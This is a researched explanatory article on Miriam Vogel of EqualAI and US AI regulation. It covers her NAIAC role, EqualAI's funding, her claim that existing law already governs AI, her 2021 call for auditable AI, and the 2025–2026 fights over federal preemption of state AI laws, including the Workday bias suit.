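# Miriam Vogel on federal AI legislation, voluntary commitments and state regulation

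## Who is Miriam Vogel, and how is AI regulated in the United States?

Miriam Vogel is an American lawyer and the president and chief executive of EqualAI, a Washington nonprofit that helps companies and policymakers set up AI governance. AI governance means the people, rules, tests and records by which an organisation controls its own use of AI. From 2022 into 2025 she also chaired the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which Congress created to advise the president on AI policy. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, and since 2025 Congress, the White House and the states have fought over who should write the rules. Vogel has spoken about those rules both as a government adviser and as the head of a group that companies pay to join.

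### From equal pay to AI

Vogel began her career as a federal law clerk in Denver, then practised entertainment and corporate law at the firm Sheppard Mullin in Los Angeles, according to a biography from Brookings, the Washington think tank. She later worked as a lawyer for the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute before joining the Obama administration, where she led the president's Equal Pay Task Force and served as acting director of justice and regulatory affairs at the White House. As associate deputy attorney general at the Justice Department, she led the creation of implicit-bias training for federal law enforcement and ran work against intellectual property theft. She was also general counsel of the consultancy WestExec Advisors, according to the D.C. Bar.

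Vogel came to AI through her equal-pay and training projects. She described them to LivePerson (2022), a chatbot company whose founder sat on EqualAI's board, as work on bias "in more traditional contexts". EqualAI, which started in 2018, addresses the same problem in software. Her work has since broadened. According to a conference biography, ASU+GSV Summit's *Miriam Vogel*, she hosts the podcast *In AI We Trust?* and co-wrote *Governing the Machine*, a book on managing the risks of AI that Bloomsbury published in October 2025.

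### What NAIAC can and cannot do

Congress provided for NAIAC in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Under the statute, published by GovInfo, the committee "shall advise the President" and the federal office that coordinates the government's AI initiative. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, provides the committee's staff. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) states that the committee functions "solely as an advisory body". So NAIAC can recommend a rule, but it cannot make one, fine a company or order an agency to act.

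The committee is also small. Under its charter, the Secretary of Commerce appoints 9 to 35 unpaid members. It costs NIST about $750,000 a year plus the equivalent of two staff, and it must report to the president and Congress at least once every three years. Its subjects range from research spending to the workforce, and include who is responsible when an AI system breaks an existing law, a question Vogel often raises in her own arguments.

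The committee's charter requires members who mention the committee while speaking in a personal capacity to say that the views are their own. An article Vogel wrote as chair is therefore evidence of what she thought, but it does not commit the committee or the government.

The committee's meeting on 28 January 2025, eight days into President Trump's second term, gives a fair idea of how it worked. Members approved ten recommendations to the new administration, according to Matt Bracken's FedScoop article *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump*. These included a national AI literacy campaign, more money and a legal footing for NIST's AI Safety Institute, and a scheme for testing AI systems that would build on FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets cloud services. Vogel commended the administration for its early attention to AI and called the list the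 start of a dialogue, but she could do little more with it. By July 2026, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* web page showed no scheduled meetings and no list of members, only an address for requesting the list.

Vogel probably stopped being chair in 2025, but these sources don't give an exact date. The Commerce Department appointed her in April 2022, and NIST's announcement lists her first among the initial members, with James Manyika of Google as vice chair. NIST's official agenda (2025) names her as chair at the January 2025 meeting, while the D.C. Bar's page for a 2025 event calls her a former chair. She must have left after that meeting and, if the D.C. Bar's description is right, before the end of the year. Members generally serve three years under the charter, which would put the end of her term in April 2025. That date is only an inference from the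 rules, and Vogel had already served beyond the charter's two-year limit for the chair with the Secretary's permission. An undated biography, Global Data Innovation's *Miriam Vogel*, still lists her as chair, but *5 Questions with EqualAI’s President & CEO Miriam Vogel*, an interview with the nonprofit Partnership on AI apparently from early 2026, lists the position among her former ones.

### Who pays for EqualAI

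EqualAI's founders set out in 2018 to reduce unconscious bias in AI, according to LivePerson's *Business leaders commemorate anniversary of EqualAI and its new leadership role* (2022). In the organisation's tax filing for 2022, which Intellispect reproduces, its mission was to make safe and responsible AI more widely available and to reduce bias. The mission statement in its filing for 2024, which Siviq reproduces, no longer mentions bias and says the organisation aims to serve "the common interest of companies" that build or use AI. Both filings list the same methods, including standard setting and policy solutions.

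The later wording fits EqualAI's legal form better. EqualAI is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce, so it is not a charity in the usual sense. A separate body, the EqualAI Charitable Foundation, has charitable status and exists to educate the public about using AI, according to Charity Navigator's *Equalai Charitable Foundation*.

EqualAI took in $542,701 in 2024, of which $500,000, or 92%, came from membership dues. Contributions came to $27,500, and the Badge programme, which trains senior executives in AI governance, brought in $15,000. EqualAI had five employees that year and spent $823,431, about $281,000 more than it took in. A class of voting members elects the board.

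Those members are large companies. EqualAI's undated *Membership* page lists Amazon's cloud business AWS, the software firm SAS, Verizon, PepsiCo, Starbucks, M&T Bank and Priceline. Some are developers, which build AI systems, but most are better described as deployers, which use them in their business. Members promise to rely on best practices such as the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance on managing AI risk. In return they get workshops, legal education and places in the Badge programme, and top-tier members help establish EqualAI's certification. Microsoft and Google DeepMind have also sent people to EqualAI's annual summit, according to its *Responsible AI Summit*. The board members whose employers are listed in EqualAI's *Leadership* include executives of Salesforce, SAS and the Motion Picture Association.

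This does not show that companies tell Vogel what to say. The 2022 filing recorded no fees for outside lobbyists, and a trade group can want regulation. But her calls for binding law deserve more weight as evidence of what she thinks than her recommendations that companies govern themselves well, because EqualAI trains companies to do the latter, while binding law would constrain the companies that fund it.

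### Four ways to govern AI

If a bank uses software to decide who gets a loan, and the software turns down qualified applicants because of their race, there are four ways to deal with the bank under American law and practice. Vogel has commented on all four, though much less on some than others.

The bank is already subject to civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, contract and tort law (the law of compensation for harm). Nobody wrote these laws for AI, but they apply when a company uses it. Lending discrimination is illegal whether a person or a program makes the decision. Vogel has argued this for years, including in a law journal article. Existing law has the advantage of being in force today, and courts and agencies know how to use it. But regulators and plaintiffs mostly act after the harm, and a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved.

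Congress could instead pass a new federal law written for AI. The law could require the bank, or the firm that built its software, to test for discrimination before anyone applies for a loan, and the requirement would be the same in every state. A bill must pass both chambers and then be signed by the president or survive a veto, and no comprehensive AI bill has become law.

States have moved faster. *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025), a commentary from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, gives several examples. Illinois has required explicit consent to collect biometric data since 2008, and a lawsuit over Facebook's facial recognition ended in a $650 million settlement. Tennessee passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices. Colorado passed one the same year on high-risk uses of AI in areas such as employment and housing. The usual complaint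 about this patchwork is that a lender operating nationally has to follow all the differing state laws at once. California's rules cause particular irritation because the state's market is so big that companies often apply them everywhere, even though people in other states never voted for the legislators who wrote them.

Finally, the bank can adopt voluntary standards. It can follow the NIST framework, join a group such as EqualAI, or make public promises, as leading AI developers did at the White House in July 2023. Experts can revise a voluntary standard in months and include technical detail that a legislature would get wrong. But the bank can also ignore the standard, and no regulator will fine it simply for doing so.

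### What preemption means

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. Suppose a state requires developers to publish safety tests before they release an AI model, and Congress then forbids states to regulate model development. A developer in that state would no longer have to publish the tests. If the state sued, the court would side with the developer because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law.

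How much state law a federal bill would block depends on its wording. One House draft from June 2026 would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That would cover the imaginary testing law, but probably not a state law on how banks use finished models to make lending decisions. Congress can also block state laws without replacing them, or set a federal minimum and let states go further, so that a company must meet the federal rule everywhere and stricter rules in some states.

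Someone can therefore want Congress to pass an AI law but oppose preemption, so that California remains free to do more.

### The fight over state laws, 2025 to 2026

Congress first came close to blocking state AI laws without a federal replacement in May 2025, when the House approved a ten-year moratorium on them as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a huge spending and tax package. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Small Business Association supported the moratorium, arguing that companies needed consistent rules and Congress needed time to write them. Seventeen Republican governors and a coalition of 40 state attorneys general objected. Civil society groups argued that local officials are often the first to hear about harm from a hiring or housing algorithm.

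A five-year compromise failed in the Senate, which voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to strike the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had initially supported the idea, turned against it because Congress had not yet passed federal protections for children and privacy. She accepted that federal law might one day displace state law, provided that the federal law existed first. Because the moratorium came with no federal rules, the vote left open whether senators would accept one that did.

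In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state's statute, so in March 2026 the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress to preempt state AI laws. State legislators do not seem to have been deterred: they introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026. Most bills never become law, so that figure is a better measure of how much states want to regulate than of how much law companies have to obey.

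The next proposals in Congress paired preemption with duties for AI developers. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the House draft with the three-year bar on state laws. Large developers would have had to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Allison Mollenkamp reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

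By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Senate negotiators were working on a tougher bill than the House draft. They wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and to let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Like the House draft, their bill would have overridden state AI laws.

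The main proposals of December 2026, by contrast, would not override stronger state laws. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three of them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Trahan, who had backed a three-year bar on state laws six months earlier, is behind the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with a single Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. None of the three had become law by 4 December 2026. The bank with the biased software is still subject to state law and to federal statutes, most of which predate the software.

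## Why does she say that AI is already regulated?

Vogel thinks it is a mistake to call AI unregulated, because existing law already covers much of what companies do with it. She argued this in a 100-page article for a New York University law journal in September 2024. Her co-authors were former Homeland Security secretary Michael Chertoff, EqualAI legal director Jim Wiley, and Rebecca Kahn, a law student who had worked at EqualAI.

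*Is Your Use of AI Violating the Law?*, by Vogel, Chertoff and colleagues, concludes that AI "does not operate in a regulatory vacuum". Earlier that year, in the Pondering AI interview *Policy and Practice with Miriam Vogel*, Vogel said that too many people think AI is lawless and "we're in the wild west", which is "just not true".

She was mainly warning companies, which she says can already lose in court over their use of AI. In Axios' *Companies carry more liability for AI than they realize*, she said many companies believe either that nobody is liable for their use of generative AI, which produces text and images, or that only its developers are. "That's just dangerous," she added. She still thinks the law needs work.

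### Five areas of law

The article covers consumer protection, civil rights, privacy, intellectual property and contracts, among other subjects.

In consumer protection, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In 2021 it alleged that Everalbum, a photo storage company, had misled users about their control over its facial recognition feature and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts after promising to delete them. The settlement required the company to delete the data and the algorithms it had built with users' photos and videos. The FTC did not need an AI law to demand this, and losing algorithms may well hurt an AI company more than a fine would.

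The Justice Department used civil rights law against Meta in 2022. Advertisers on Facebook could use a Meta tool to reach people similar to an audience they had chosen. According to the department, the tool relied partly on race, religion and sex, so some users did not see housing ads. Meta agreed to stop using it for housing. Credit law goes further by giving rejected borrowers the right to a specific explanation. Rohit Chopra, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), said that a lender owes this explanation even if it uses a complex algorithm that it doesn't understand.

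Children's privacy law requires websites and apps for children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's personal information. The government accused WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo of marketing a weight-loss app to children as young as eight and illegally collecting their data. In a 2022 settlement, the company agreed to pay $1.5 million and, as with Everalbum, had to destroy algorithms derived from the data.

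The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in an image made by his algorithm, Creativity Machine. The US Copyright Office refused because a human has to be the author, and a federal judge agreed in 2023. A company may therefore be unable to stop competitors from copying artwork that it had AI produce.

The contract example involves Darkstore, which ran a same-day delivery app. Darkstore hired a marketing firm to promote the app through social media influencers, then refused to pay. Its chief executive said the firm had used AI-generated lookalikes of influencers. A federal court in California found this defence meritless in 2023. Darkstore had approved the influencers and the firm had met the agreed terms, including the size of the audience, so the alleged use of AI made no difference.

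These examples vary in how much they prove. Everalbum, Meta and WW International all settled, so no judge had to decide how the old statutes apply to AI. The copyright and contract disputes did reach a judge, but neither was about a person harmed by an AI system.

Some of the article's best examples are court rulings against governments. In Houston, teachers lost their jobs after a private company's algorithm rated them "ineffective", and the company refused to reveal how the algorithm worked, even to the school district. A federal court found in 2017 that the teachers had not had enough information to check their scores, which violated their right to due process, and the parties later settled. In West Virginia, a court objected to the use of an algorithm to cut people's Medicaid benefits when they had not been told what standards it applied. One woman had lost nearly half her benefits and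 had to leave her home for an emergency care facility. But the constitutional right to due process applies only to governments, so people applying for jobs at private companies can't rely on it.

Vogel and her co-authors call the article an introduction, not a complete list of applicable law. They acknowledge that the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law and that courts have not yet settled whether developers may train AI on copyrighted work without permission.

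They also describe why it is hard to sue over a defective AI product. The plaintiff must show that the defect existed before the system left the developer's control, which is difficult if the system changes as it takes in new data. The plaintiff must also point to a reasonable alternative design, and the industry has not agreed on what one would look like. Some courts have declined to treat AI as a product at all. The authors write that new regulations "will indeed be necessary", but they expect courts to resolve most questions of liability under existing law.

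### A hiring tool that rejects the wrong people

Suppose an employer buys a program that ranks résumés. The program gives low scores to older applicants and to people with long gaps in their work history, some of whom were out of work because of a disability.

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects older applicants. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, used it to sue iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company. The agency alleged that iTutorGroup had programmed its recruiting software to reject older applicants automatically. In August 2023 the company agreed to pay $365,000, to be shared among more than 200 people.

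In guidance from May 2022, the EEOC and the Justice Department warned that using a chatbot to filter out job applicants with long gaps in employment may violate the Americans with Disabilities Act if a disability caused the gaps. The act also requires employers to make reasonable accommodations. An applicant with a speech impediment might need one, for example, if software scores video interviews by speech patterns, because the scoring could be unfair to them.

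If the program also disfavours women or Black applicants, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies. Local law may add duties, as in New York City, which requires an annual bias test of automated hiring tools and notice to applicants.

iTutorGroup was a fairly easy case, since someone had allegedly told the software to reject people by age. A program that learns from past hiring decisions can discriminate without any such instruction. Amazon found this out with an experimental recruiting tool. The company had trained it on ten years of résumés, and because men had made up most of the successful applicants, it learned to penalise women. Amazon abandoned the tool in 2018. Had it been used, rejected women could have argued disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral-looking practice is unlawful if it harms a protected group without adequate justification. Nobody has to have intended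 the harm.

"The user is the one who will be found liable," Vogel said in the Pondering AI interview, meaning the employer that deploys the software rather than the firm that sold it. Her reason was that the EEOC did not think civil rights laws applied as well to technology vendors, except in their own hiring. Employers therefore could not assume that a vendor's testing would protect them.

Her advice to employers is sound. In its guidance on both disability and Title VII, the EEOC took the view that an employer can be liable for a tool another company designed. The employer might try to recover its losses from the vendor under the warranties that commercial law implies in sales of goods, but software makers often try to disclaim them.

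An employer and a vendor can both be liable for the same rejection. The law journal article is more careful on this point than Vogel was in the interview, because it advises everyone who builds, buys, licenses or deploys AI to consider their own liability.

### The case against the vendor

The article also discusses the lawsuit that best tests her remark. In February 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells human resources software to employers, alleging that its AI tools disproportionately rejected applicants based on race, age and disability. He said he had applied for as many as 100 jobs with employers that used Workday and been turned down every time, but he did not sue those employers in this case.

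The case against Workday is continuing. In May 2025 the court provisionally let applicants pursue the age claim together, and more than 15,000 have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company, according to Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026). The claims under California law survived because Workday is headquartered in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

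On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Rita Lin to break up the age group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Its central argument, which resembles Vogel's remark, is that it only sells the software, and that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject. Whether Workday acted as an employer's agent would then depend on the particular job, which would make a mass lawsuit unworkable.

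Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored, sorted or screened most of the 15,000. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it. Workday adds that applicants reported the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, just over four years after Mobley sued.

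Vogel's prediction was too confident, because Workday, a vendor, has spent years defending itself against claims that, by her account, belong mainly with employers. She may still be right about who loses, since no court has found Workday liable for discrimination. A win for Workday in March wouldn't settle that, because individual applicants could continue with their own claims.

The dispute over evidence is the bigger problem for her wider argument. Even if the law forbids what the software did, an applicant who has seen only a rejection email still has to show that the software did it.

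### How firm is the claim?

Vogel once doubted that liability for discrimination would carry over easily to decisions made by AI systems. "Theoretically, these liabilities and rights would transfer with ease", she wrote in a 2021 article, *To ensure inclusivity, the Biden administration must double down on AI development*, but the agencies' record and the lack of precedent suggested otherwise. She wanted agencies to spell out which AI practices they would investigate and under which laws.

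Over the next two years they did much of that. After the disability guidance of 2022, the Justice Department, the FTC, the CFPB and the EEOC issued a joint statement in April 2023 promising to use their existing powers against bias in automated systems. The EEOC issued its Title VII guidance in May. When Vogel told companies in 2024 that they were on notice, she had these documents in mind. The main change since 2021 was that the agencies had said they would act. The civil rights statutes had hardly changed, and courts had decided few cases.

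Agencies can change how they enforce a law without a vote in Congress. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, that told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. That matters a great deal when a résumé-screening program has learned a bias from old hiring data, but much less when someone has set it to reject older applicants. The order did not repeal any statute, and private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still sue, but they have to pay for the case and gather the evidence themselves. A company that once had reason to fear a federal investigation may now worry only about a slow private lawsuit.

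Vogel nonetheless said in September 2025, in Tech Brew's *This AI safety leader says it's a mistake*, that "expecting a significant increase in liability is a sure thing." She cited the potential for harm and the deep pockets of the companies involved, but acknowledged that plaintiffs had only started to bring liability cases.

The number of AI lawsuits was almost certain to rise, because it started so low. The law journal article cites a Stanford count of more than 100 AI-related cases in the United States in 2022, 6.5 times as many as in 2016, and only one of the 2022 cases was a tort claim. More liability is less certain, because companies may win their cases, as Workday may against Mobley. Vogel also had a reason to stress the danger, because she was promoting a book on how to avoid it and EqualAI trains executives to do the same.

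### The same premise, a different conclusion

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also holds that AI is "far from the Wild West". In an essay on proposals to block state AI laws, written after September 2025, it argues that laws against particular harms adapt better to new technology than laws about the technology itself. For example, courts have punished lawyers for filing briefs with citations that AI invented, without needing a new rule. Cato quotes Chopra, the former CFPB director, who said there is "no AI exemption to the laws on the books".

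Vogel uses this premise to tell companies to be careful, while Cato uses it to reassure legislators that they can wait. Cato says only that existing law "may" deal with many of the risks, but it plainly leans towards the view that new AI law is unnecessary. It worries about too much enforcement as well as too little. Agencies could stretch old rules and deter useful products, so Cato suggests regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator suspends some rules for a limited time and observes the results. Vogel and her co-authors accept the same premise but still expect new regulation to be necessary.

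Their argument is stronger, at least on hiring. If Workday is right that almost none of the 15,000 applicants can show that its AI scored them, then a law against discrimination does little for them unless they have some way to find out whether it did. Rules like New York City's, which require notice and bias tests, would produce some of the missing evidence before anyone sued. Cato could reply that lenders already have to explain a refusal, whether a person or a program made it, and that Congress could give every job applicant the same right without mentioning AI. That law would be technology-neutral, as Cato prefers, but it would still be a new law.

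## What new federal law has she asked for, and what does she say about state laws?

Vogel made her most detailed requests for new federal law on 13 October 2021, when she testified before a House task force on AI. Most were mild, except for her request that Congress require companies to let outsiders test the AI systems behind their most important decisions. In later interviews she has said that AI needs more rules but has rarely said which ones, and she has said very little about whether states should write them.

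### Four requests to Congress

Vogel's mildest request, in her written statement, *Testimony of Miriam Vogel* (2021), was for Congress to clarify that laws against employment discrimination apply equally when an employer follows an AI system's recommendation. She says they already do, so the clarification would have given employers no new duties. It might still have been worth making. Federal agencies later put the same view into guidance, but an agency can withdraw guidance far more easily than Congress can repeal a statute. Neither guidance nor a statute helps much if a president tells agencies not to enforce the law.

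She also wanted Congress to specify what sellers of training data should tell buyers, much as food makers have to print nutrition labels. A lender that bought records of past mortgages might learn from the label that few borrowers lived in rural areas, and that software trained on the records could misjudge rural applicants. In the 2024 Pondering AI interview, she warned that AI systems change, so a label goes out of date unless somebody has a duty to update it, and that a school district needs a different explanation than an engineer does.

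A third idea was for companies to give regulators an outline of their AI governance plan and the name of the person responsible for it. They could do this in routine filings to bodies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, the FTC and the Department of Labor. Investigators would then know whom to question, and the filing could embarrass a company that had ignored its own plan, though it would not show that a hiring tool is fair.

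Vogel's strongest request was for "mandates for auditable AI" in what she called pivotal functions, including hiring, lending and decisions about health care. She described a test in which outsiders query the system with real or invented cases. For example, an auditor could send a lender's software thousands of invented loan applications in pairs, matching applicants with the same income and debts, one living in a mostly white ZIP code and the other in a mostly Black one. If the software kept approving the applicant from the mostly white ZIP code and refusing the other, the auditor would have evidence of discrimination without reading any code. The job applicants suing Workday lack this kind of evidence.

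Vogel's mandate for auditable AI would require companies to make testing possible, but not to pay for a test every year. She wrote only that there should be "an expectation" of routine, external audits, with results that the public can easily find. She did not say who would approve the auditors, what result would count as a failure or what would happen to a company that failed. New York City now has such a rule for hiring tools, but Congress has not passed one.

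### What she told the task force

Vogel did not mention the mandate in her five-minute oral statement. According to the official transcript, the House Committee on Financial Services' *Beyond I, Robot* (2022), she recommended routine audits as good practice and then gave Congress a shorter and less demanding list of requests: reinforce discrimination law, set an example in how the government buys and builds AI, and offer incentives for retraining workers. She also enthusiastically supported the AI bill of rights that the White House science office had proposed a week earlier, although Bill Foster, the task force's chairman, said he had yet to see a draft. A year later, the White House published a nonbinding blueprint and named EqualAI among the groups it had consulted, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

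Anthony Gonzalez, the senior Republican on the task force, asked whether regulators should judge AI by its outputs instead of examining its inner workings. Vogel wanted a balance. She said testing outputs was essential because so much AI was already in use and past the design stage. She thought it would also help to understand some of the inner workings of AI used for sensitive decisions.

Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat who used to run a utility, said he had built an algorithm there that predicted revenue extremely well, but he had no idea how it worked. He asked how a regulator could keep such algorithms auditable. The kind of test Vogel had described in writing partly addresses this problem, because an auditor can compare a system's answers without understanding how it reaches them. In the transcript, though, she replied mainly that auditors should not hold all algorithms to one standard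 and that acceptable thresholds would depend on context.

That is reasonable, but before a company could comply, someone would have to decide what to measure and set limits for each use, such as how large a gap in approval rates a lender may have before it must change its software. Another witness, Meredith Broussard of New York University, mentioned software that can check an algorithm for any of 21 kinds of mathematical fairness, and Foster joked that he was fascinated to learn which one she would advocate. Some of these definitions conflict, so a system can pass one test and fail another.

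Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked about independent auditors. Vogel wanted the country to rely on them more and to build up the infrastructure for their work, but did not mention requiring companies to hire them. When Jake Auchincloss, also a Massachusetts Democrat, asked whether social media companies should be liable for their algorithms, Vogel did not respond. The only witness who did was Aaron Cooper of BSA, a software trade group.

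Vogel was somewhere in the middle of the witnesses. Cooper wanted companies to assess the risks of their own systems and document how they addressed those risks. Vogel called in writing for outside audits with public results, which would have demanded more of companies. Broussard said plainly that AI needs regulation, and suggested that the United States both register and audit high-risk systems.

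### What a president can do without Congress

On 22 April 2021, six months before the hearing, Vogel published her article urging the Biden administration to do more on AI. None of its proposals for regulating AI required a new statute. Vogel wanted an executive order requiring agencies to check their own AI regularly for discriminatory results. She was particularly worried about benefits such as Medicaid, because the government must be able to explain why it has cut someone's payments.

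She also proposed a checklist, including questions about civil rights, for every federal purchase of AI. Federal contract spending was expected to exceed $600 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, so many companies would have had a good reason to answer the questions well. This is a clever way to regulate without a law, but it only affects companies that want to sell to the government. It would make no difference to a private employer that buys a résumé screener from a firm with no federal contracts.

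President Biden issued a broad executive order on AI in October 2023. Vogel told Pondering AI that it contained 150 assignments for more than 50 agencies and quasi-government bodies, and called it the most sweeping in history. But a new president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders, and President Trump revoked this one on his first day back in office in January 2025.

NAIAC's recommendations while Vogel was chair were also largely about the government itself. The committee advised stronger AI leadership in federal agencies and the White House, and Vogel was pleased when the administration told agencies to appoint chief AI officers. In Washington AI Network's *Episode 2* (2023), she said the committee had also proposed a White House task force on technology, led by the vice president. The committee hoped the Justice Department would get more resources for AI cases. It came closest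 to requesting new law in January 2025, when it proposed giving NIST's AI Safety Institute a legal footing. That proposal would not have regulated companies, and it was the view of a committee of experts, not necessarily Vogel's own.

### Regulation as a tool

In the same 2023 interview, the host, Tammy Haddad, asked Vogel what she would like to happen next in Congress. Vogel praised the members who were learning about AI but did not name a bill to regulate it. She said her "bias" was to start from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which already had broad support, and make its practices standard in government or in international agreements.

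Vogel did back one bill, which would have created a National AI Research Resource to give academics and others outside the leading companies access to computing power, data and places to test AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer were among its sponsors. The proposed funding was $2.6 billion over about five years, which Vogel thought was modest. She cited a calculation by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that Britain's plans would come to $9.9 billion if scaled up to the size of the American economy. She also pointed out that most technology companies supported the bill, which is not surprising, since it would have spent public money on research without restricting anyone.

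Vogel complained in that interview that courts were reaching conflicting results in AI cases, which left companies unsure what to do. She suggested helping judges understand the technology, though many people would take the conflicting results as an argument for a clear federal statute.

Vogel gave her fullest account of what regulation is for in a 2024 Pondering AI interview. "Like AI, regulation is a tool," she said. Used well, it builds trust and lets companies, consumers and the government know what to expect of each other. It can also be "onerous" or "overbearing", but she did not think it was bad in itself and believed it could encourage innovation.

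She compared this to travel. People board planes because they trust the safety standards and the systems that keep planes apart. They drive because cars have seatbelts and airbags, and because other drivers mostly stay in their lanes. Speed limits vary from place to place, she said, "but we know there is a speed limit." She thought some AI issues had to be "standardized and regulated", but did not want identical rules for every use.

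The weakness of this principle is that it is hard to disagree with. A libertarian and a supporter of strict licensing could both accept that AI needs some speed limits and still disagree about what they should be. Vogel did not say which issues needed a common standard. The law journal article of that September was equally general about the new regulation it called necessary.

### A more detailed case for a federal law

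Writing for Brookings, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) have since supplied the kind of detail that Vogel left out. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, they want the government to license frontier models, the most capable AI systems. A developer would first need an audit by an approved independent agency, which would apply standards from a neutral technical body such as NIST. The audit would count as approved after a set time, an idea they borrow from the federal review of company mergers. Serious violations could bring criminal as well as civil penalties.

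Beier and MacCarthy, like Vogel, want outsiders to check AI, but for different dangers. They would limit the standards, at least at first, to cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of human control. Their law would cover whoever provides a model to the public. A bank that uses biased software to reject loan applications would not need a licence, although it would still have to obey existing law. Vogel's 2021 mandate would have covered the bank, but not a chatbot that could help someone design a virus. The most advanced system she mentioned in her testimony was GPT-3, a 2020 language model, and she was worried about its biases, not about what it might enable people to do.

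Congress could therefore pass both without much overlap. The Brookings plan is easier to turn into a bill because a developer could tell from it who would check the model and what the penalty for a violation might be. Its automatic approval is risky, though, because a dangerous model could go ahead if the licensing office had too few experts to read an audit in time.

Mandatory audits are also less radical than they were in 2021. Beier and MacCarthy report that Illinois now requires annual outside audits of large AI models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the law. No record has turned up of Vogel endorsing any of the federal bills of 2025 and 2026, including those that would require something close to what she asked for.

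### Should companies wait for the states?

Vogel's comments on state AI laws are mostly about timing. In September 2025 she told Tech Brew that an organisation often needs 18 months to two years to build an AI governance system, so companies "don't have time" to wait for state regulations or court rulings. She compared waiting to setting up cybersecurity after a break-in.

Colorado's AI Act is a good test of this advice. The governor signed it in May 2024, and the original deadline was 1 February 2026, a little over 20 months later. The act would have required developers of high-risk AI to take reasonable steps to prevent harms such as discrimination, including by assessing the impact of their tools, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Blitz Over Colorado's AI Law* (2025). If Vogel's estimate is right, a company that began work immediately would have finished between November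 2025 and May 2026, so it could have missed the deadline by up to about three months. A company that waited a year would have had almost no chance of meeting it.

But in August 2025, after fierce lobbying by industry and consumer groups, Colorado legislators postponed the deadline to the end of June 2026. On 9 April 2026, the AI company xAI sued to stop the law. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). Three days after that, the court blocked enforcement completely. The legislature then passed SB 189, a narrower law that Kelley Drye's *New Privacy Perspectives Episode* (2026) describes as effectively a repeal and replacement.

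So a company that ignored the Colorado act for two years never had to comply with it, while more careful companies had spent money preparing for some duties that no longer exist. This weakens Vogel's argument but does not refute it, because much of what she recommends, such as knowing which AI tools the company uses, putting someone in charge of them and keeping records of tests, would be useful under any law. Federal discrimination law applied in Colorado the whole time, and a company sued under it would want those records. Paperwork designed to satisfy one new state statute is a worse investment, at least until it is clear the statute will survive.

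Her estimate of 18 months to two years is also a rule of thumb. She gave no data for it, and a bank with hundreds of models will presumably need longer than a shop with one chatbot.

### No recorded position on preemption

Tech Brew's interviewer observed that some states were trying to fill the void in federal law and asked Vogel what this meant for AI governance. She answered that existing law already covers AI. She mentioned state regulations only to say that companies should not wait for them, and did not say whether she wanted more or fewer.

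The law journal article is just as neutral. Vogel and colleagues noted that 21 of 60 state AI bills passed in 2022 and that nine states enacted 14 AI laws in 2023, but they did not say whether this was good or bad. Their passage on state governments mentions Colorado only for setting up a body to study AI, although the governor had signed the state's AI Act four months before the article came out.

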